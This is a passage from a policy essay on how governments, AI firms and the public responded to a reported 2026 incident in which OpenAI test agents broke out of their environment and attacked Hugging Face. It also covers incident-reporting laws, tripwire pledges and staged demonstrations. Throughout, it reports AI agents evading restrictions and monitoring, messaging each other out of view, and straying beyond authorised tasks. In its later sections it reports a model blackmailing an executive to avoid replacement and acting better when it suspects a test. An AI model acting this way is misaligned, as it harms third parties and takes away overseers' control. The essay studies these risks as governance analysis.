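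More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sam Altman had not signed when Astral Codex Ten wrote about the letter, but OpenAI's official account appeared to endorse it. Altman said in an interview that the attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally".

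The letter doesn't ask anyone to stop, and Soares dismissed it as too little, too late. The journalist Shakeel Hashim saw its main purpose as creating common knowledge. Each company thinks that stopping alone would achieve nothing because its rivals would continue. If all of them would stop as long as the others did, they need to know that about each other. The letter made this easier to find out among American companies, but it did little to show what Chinese companies would do.

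Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also supported slowing down. Later that month, OpenAI announced another pause in training its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

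That was probably the strongest thing any developer did, since OpenAI gave up a product before it had hurt anyone. But it was one company's decision about one model. Other frontier models came out in November, so the industry as a whole slowed down only briefly, if at all.

### What governments did

On 3 August, fifteen states led by Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They told the company to pause the testing that had led to the attack (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena, which OpenAI could not simply ignore.

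The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, presented the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build ways to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents, and backed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders.

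Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI and held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Hobbhahn told the senators, "These are our warning shots," but they disagreed about what to do. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared her worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their AI causes.

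A hearing about agents that attacked an American company turned partly into an argument about China. Tan's model describes this race between the United States and China, and the attack did nothing to convince either country that the other would stop.

President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

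California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta rejected "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety. He therefore needs to prove only that OpenAI was careless or misleading, much as Klonick had recommended. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

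The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for example by including every misleading statement. The state's other demands matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants a court order that would force the company to monitor its tests and run them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

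| Response | Binding or voluntary? | Lasting or ended? | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | Voluntary | Ended after two weeks | Both security and loss of control |
| OpenAI's new monitoring rules | Voluntary | Meant to last, but agents later switched off some monitoring | Both |
| "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay | Voluntary | Lasting as public positions | Loss of control |
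| OpenAI's second pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary | Pause had no fixed end; October release cancelled | Loss of control |
| The states' letter and Alabama's subpoena | The subpoena is binding | Investigation opened in August | Safety of OpenAI's testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Binding if passed | A proposal | Loss of control |
| White House accord | Voluntary | In place since September | General oversight |
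| California's lawsuit | Binding if the state wins | Undecided | Unsafe testing and hacking |

Most of the lasting responses are voluntary, and the binding ones depend on a court or on Congress. The government measures deal more with careless testing than with the possibility that a future AI will resist being stopped. They are still useful to people who fear that larger danger, because better test environments would make such an AI easier to keep track of.

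### What the public made of it

Changes in public opinion are harder to attribute to the attack. Half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI over a year earlier. A survey in the autumn of 2026 would reflect the effect of the attack, but also of the later incidents, Amodei's essay and people's worries about their jobs.

In a protest organised by Michaël Trazzi, campaigners marched on the headquarters of major AI companies and demanded that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else does. Several executives had already hinted at such a promise. Astral Codex Ten found the marches slightly surreal because the protesters seemed to suspect that the people they were shouting at agreed with them.

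### How much did the attack cause?

The US government had begun to change its approach before July. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials and bank regulators in April. In early June Trump ordered a classified process for evaluating what new models could do in cyberattacks, and the government then used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models for about two weeks. It also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the attack. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that the attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but it came only months after Mythos and pointed in the same direction.

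The Kill Switch Act appeared one day after OpenAI's disclosure, so most of it was probably already written. Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict this: the attack supplied a problem to which an existing proposal could be attached. It may have drawn attention to the bill without being the reason it was written.

The states' letter and California's lawsuit are much more closely connected to the attack. Neither would probably have taken its present form without a named victim and a public confession. By the time California sued, OpenAI had published a record of the warnings it had missed. California's case also relies on dozens of other incidents, but the state learned about many of them by investigating OpenAI, which it had reason to do after July.

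The developers' responses had several causes. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards both because of the attack and because of what the Astra models could do. The employees' letter is about AI that automates AI development, which has little to do with hacking a test, and rapid progress would have worried many of the signatories even without the attack. OpenAI's second pause followed a new incident, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of that model's own test results. Perhaps the attack made managers readier to act on such results, since the company had let tests continue after seeing agents misbehave in May and June, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure that effect.

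The attack also encouraged some people to want more powerful AI made available to more people. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in, commercial American models refused to help because the material looked like a cyberattack, so the company used a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. He had a commercial interest in that conclusion, because Hugging Face hosts open models. But Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, also argued that the United States should support open models able to compete with Chinese ones. Other specialists expected governments to restrict open models.

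### Was it a warning shot?

The attack was a warning shot in the loose sense. It was also a public display of misalignment, unless Khlaaf is right that a faulty reward explains everything. Even then, researchers expect faulty rewards to be one of the main causes of misalignment.

The attack was less "clean" than it first looked. AI agents clearly carried it out, but OpenAI had removed safeguards, set impossible tasks and left the agents' reasoning unmonitored, so people had plenty of evidence whether they wanted to blame the company or the technology. Their disagreement fits Gwern's remark that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than a fact. The attack did too much harm to count as a warning shot under Gwern's definition, and far too little under the EA Forum's.

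There is little sign that the attack was a strong warning shot. Kokotajlo's definition requires most sceptics to change their minds. Among the best-known, Narayanan and Kapoor partly did, Klonick and Higgins saw a careless company and a lot of hype, and Cowen was apparently reassured. A handful of professional writers is too small a sample to settle the matter, but their reactions don't suggest that most sceptics changed their minds. Segerie's definition requires most policy-makers to want AI development to stop. That did not happen in Washington, where the president promised not to slow AI down and senators from both parties worried about falling behind China.

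Much of the visible alarm came from people who already took AI risk seriously. Astral Codex Ten found it puzzling that Altman was shaken by an event clearly predicted by arguments he had read for years. By Bayes' rule, it should not have changed his beliefs much. But people often don't act on a risk they believe in until it affects them, and Altman's company had just spent weeks cleaning up after its own agents.

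The attack worked better as a galvanizing event, because it moved state prosecutors and some members of Congress to act, although others concluded that America needs stronger open models. It also worked a little like a fire alarm inside the AI companies. After the letter, an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who favoured a slowdown knew that the chief scientist did too, and that colleagues also knew this. The heads of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not signed when the letter came out, and no letter could give that engineer any assurance about a laboratory in China.

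## Can people prepare for a warning shot or produce one?

Two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI received an alert from a security tool, but the staff on call let the test continue. A rule that such an alert always stops the test might have prevented the attack. People who don't want to depend on good judgement at such moments have tried four approaches: preparing explanations and remedies before an event, requiring companies to report incidents, promising what they will do if a danger sign appears, and demonstrating dangerous behaviour where it should hurt nobody.

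### Preparing before anything happens

Eleven months before that alert, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warned in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that nobody had clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write rules for escalating concerns and practise them in regular exercises. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. OpenAI adopted its rule about pausing work after the most serious alerts only after its agents had broken into another company.

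Such rules are hard to write because people don't agree on what to look for. "Loss of control" appears in California's AI law and in European rules, but Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that policymakers have no shared definition they can act on. An engineer on call needs something more specific, such as "an agent has reached the internet from a test that should be offline".

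Gruetzemacher (2026) says very little work covers what to do once an AI is already operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it and limiting the damage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that China could build on the emergency system it has developed since the early 2000s for other disasters. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants in a RAND exercise about an imagined crisis with rebellious robots wanted a detailed response plan written before such a crisis.

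The most ambitious preparations aim at stopping AI development altogether. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, before anyone agrees to use it. So far this is mainly a list of about 400 research questions, such as which legal powers the US president could use to halt AI development tomorrow, whether officials would have more than one independent way to shut off a data centre, and what a company should do if it catches its own AI scheming. Most governments don't share Barnett and Scher's preference for a halt that might last decades, but a government could want the ability to stop AI development without planning to use it.

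Preparation also means explaining the danger early enough for people to recognise it. In experiments from the 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people television news about poverty. Those who saw stories about particular poor people were more likely to blame the poor than those who saw reports on general trends. A story about one careless AI company may similarly lead people to demand changes only at that company. Some campaigners therefore want to decide in advance who will brief officials and journalists in the first 72 hours after an incident.

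The July attack shows the risk of moving that fast. Early reports got the agents' motive wrong, and investigators took more than a month to publish a correction. An explanation prepared before the facts are known should probably leave the motive blank.

### Who has to report an incident?

If a company doesn't have to disclose an incident, people outside it may never learn from it. For example, other nuclear plants got no clear instructions based on the near miss at Davis-Besse before the accident at Three Mile Island. Three sets of rules now try to prevent similar failures to share information about AI incidents.

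| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| What companies report | "Critical safety incidents", most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | "Serious incidents", including disrupted infrastructure, security breaches and deaths |
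| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that hurts someone. The second is a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The third is a catastrophic risk that comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.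 The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

OpenAI told the public about the attack on Hugging Face, even though it could have argued that the law didn't require a report. The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

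The law's bigger gap is that it probably did not cover the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May, which was the best chance to warn people in time. Nobody had been hurt, and using a message board is not clearly a deception of the developer. If the message board had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state within 15 days, by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack.

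Europe's rules fit the July attack better because they treat serious security breaches as a separate category. Lawyers could still dispute how the rules apply to an experimental model that OpenAI never put on sale. Signing the code of practice that contains the deadlines is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents either way. Signatories must also investigate the root cause, update the authorities every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Their reports should include data on near misses too, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

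New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over its law, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the deadline as a marked departure from California's law, although the final version of New York's law brought the two closer in other ways. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation can still delay the report.

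Even a prompt report may reach only a few officials. California exempts these reports from its public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary, but it will be anonymised and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Another AI company whose agents were leaving each other messages might learn from the summary only that an unnamed company had a similar problem the year before.

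Companies will be more candid if a report can't embarrass them, which is a reason for some secrecy. Aviation has found a reasonable compromise. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and passes on urgent hazards without waiting for an annual summary. AI laws could copy this, but there are so few companies at the frontier that readers would often guess which one was involved.

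Employees can also provide warnings. California protects staff who assess the risk of critical incidents if they report their concerns, and companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their published safety frameworks, according to CalMatters (2025). In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses out of public view, which is where OpenAI's agents were working. It is too early to tell how well any of these laws work, because New York's hasn't taken effect and California has yet to publish its first summary.

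### Promises fixed in advance

A tripwire is an observable condition chosen in advance, paired with a promise to take a specific action once it is met. It could replace the missing fire alarm in the way Grace suggested. If every AI company publicly promises to stop training when a model passes a certain test, an engineer who calls for a halt after the test is only asking the company to keep its word. Each company also knows what its rivals have promised, so it has less reason to fear stopping alone.

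Crossing a clear threshold may also alarm people more than a gradual trend. In a 2025 study, Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed people data about a town's warming winters. Those who saw whether the local lake had frozen each year judged the effect of climate change to be greater than did those who saw a graph of temperatures. A tripwire similarly turns a gradual rise in AI abilities into a yes-or-no result.

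People who decide in advance what event would change their mind have to choose one that would happen early enough to act on. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, Segerie describes asking a researcher what would change their mind. The researcher answered that an AI would have to take control of a data centre, which Segerie thought would probably be too late.

Europe's code of practice includes a weaker form of the idea. CSET explains that companies set their own limit on acceptable risk, but must do so in advance so that they can't adjust it when a model is ready to sell. Two companies have since tested how binding such promises are.

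When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

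Anthropic's change makes sense in a race, but the same reasoning applied just as strongly in 2023, and competitors will usually be close when the pledge matters most. Safety policies contained similar exceptions even before the rewrite. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without them. Anthropic did pause some riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, so it can still hold back without a pledge, but its rivals can't count on it to do so.

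OpenAI kept its promise on paper, and the promise was tested in practice. Its Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability as being able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". If a model reached that level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard", as quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

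After the July attack, in which agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, some safety experts thought that OpenAI's models had already reached this level. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked. The company could dispute the experts' view, because one successful attack doesn't prove that a model can break into "many" hardened systems.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, after resuming training, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began to release the model. Only a small group can use its strongest hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

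Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. The company held back some work, strengthened its controls and limited access before it formally declared Astra Critical. The framework also required it only to specify adequate safeguards before resuming work, which is a low bar. But "halt further development" seems to mean more than pausing the work that fell short of new controls. Four days after the largest training run restarted, the public learned that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

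The tripwire probably made OpenAI more careful with Astra, but it couldn't work as an alarm for anyone else, because OpenAI decided both when the model had reached the threshold and when the company could continue.

Mengesha proposes a public register of emergency plans. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for each, including what would trigger action and how much money they had set aside. Some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. He cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to prevent a climate disaster. Cooperation collapses when the players don't know where the threshold for disaster lies, even though they all want to avoid the disaster. A register could help by showing each company what the others intend to do. However, Mengesha expects companies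 to resist, because they would bear the costs and most of the benefits would go to everybody else.

### Showing the danger without the harm

In June 1997, hackers from the US National Security Agency attacked the Pentagon's computers in an exercise approved by the Pentagon's military leaders. They used only tools that anybody could get, and they broke in within days. In December 1998, the Pentagon set up its first task force to defend its networks. This is encouraging for people who want to demonstrate what AI can do, but real hackers had also broken into military computers in February 1998, so the task force can't be credited to the exercise alone.

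There is less evidence about AI. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, officials saw an experiment in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader at an imaginary company, traded on an illegal tip and lied to its manager about the reason. The summit's declaration was already written, so the demonstration can't explain it. ControlAI, a campaign group, said in 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, and by December more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. But politicians who agree to a briefing may already be worried. A better test would be to offer briefings to a random half of a group of officials and compare what the two halves did afterwards.

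Critics object that such demonstrations are contrived. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AIs to experiments of the 1970s that seemed to show apes learning language. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, ran too few control conditions and were too quick to see human motives in their subjects.

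Anthropic's best-known experiment from that year is open to some of this criticism. Its researchers gave AI models access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the models. Many tried blackmail. The researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being replaced. But Claude Opus 4 threatened the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it thought it was being tested. If an AI behaves better when it suspects a test, an obviously artificial demonstration may understate the danger.

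People can also dismiss an incident that has a real victim. After the attack on Hugging Face, some people told Platformer's author it was a marketing stunt. Demonstrations will probably be more persuasive to officials who are unsure what AI can do than to people who distrust whoever is demonstrating it.

Barnett and Scher want researchers to set up controlled scenarios that are convincing but not dangerous. A case from ordinary software shows why consent matters in such tests. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, discovered that researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately flawed code to show that it could get past their checks. The researchers said they had made sure that none of it would be used. But while the Pentagon's leaders had approved the attack on their own networks, the Linux maintainers had not agreed to be test subjects,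 and they banned the whole university from contributing.

Consent is not enough, because a test can affect people outside it. OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute both meant their hacking tests to measure a danger safely, not to stage an accident, but people outside still bore the consequences. Anyone who demonstrates a dangerous ability should therefore have to show that the containment works before turning the safeguards off.

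Staging a warning shot would mean letting people be harmed without their consent, or hiding that the incident was arranged. This would be wrong, and it would give sceptics good reason to doubt every later incident. A company that noticed a flaw and left it alone in the hope of a useful scare would be doing much the same thing. Elmore's objection to wishing for warning shots is less clear-cut, since a wish by itself hurts nobody, but a person who wants an incident may be slower to prevent one.

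### False alarms

Even good tests for rare dangers produce many false alarms. Suppose one new model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so roughly 85 percent of its alarms would be false. If every alarm led to a pause, developers would pause between six and seven times for each dangerous model they caught. Those pauses would be worthwhile if the danger is an irreversible catastrophe, but managers might stop using the test after the first dozen false alarms.

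Research on weather warnings gives mixed evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. A one-standard-deviation rise in the rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents who had faced two hurricane warnings in the summer of 1996 and found that the first, a false alarm, had little effect on whether people evacuated for the second. A 2019 survey in the south-eastern United States also found that local false-alarm rates did not predict whether people took shelter from tornadoes.

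In a laboratory experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn gave people advice on whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, then asked them to decide. People followed the advice less when it had often been wrong. Telling them the probability of frost improved their decisions more than modestly reducing false alarms did. This suggests that a company should say "we think there is a 10 percent chance that this model can escape" instead of only calling it dangerous, because a harmless outcome then wouldn't discredit the warning.

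In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and people have cited the episode ever since to mock later warnings. Weather forecasters learn by the next morning whether they were right, but if an AI company delays a model and nothing bad happens, nobody may ever know whether the delay was unnecessary or prevented harm.

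### A good plan for the wrong problem

Barnett and Scher worry that people will answer an emergency with "shallow, local patches". After the July incident, the obvious patch was a better test environment, which would make it harder for agents to reach another company but wouldn't change what they try to do. A plan drafted in advance can make this problem worse, because officials with a finished proposal may stop asking whether it fits what happened.

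OpenAI's tripwire has this weakness because its Critical level measures how well a model can hack, not whether it keeps to its authorised tasks. The agents in July were alarming mostly because they attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. A less skilled model could do that too, and a very skilled one might never do it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't keep to its authorised tasks.

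Mengesha gives examples that fall between the existing categories, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but can't improve itself any further. Companies could look for such gaps by checking their plans against past incidents, including small ones. For example, a plan that wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's tests in May needs to be revised.
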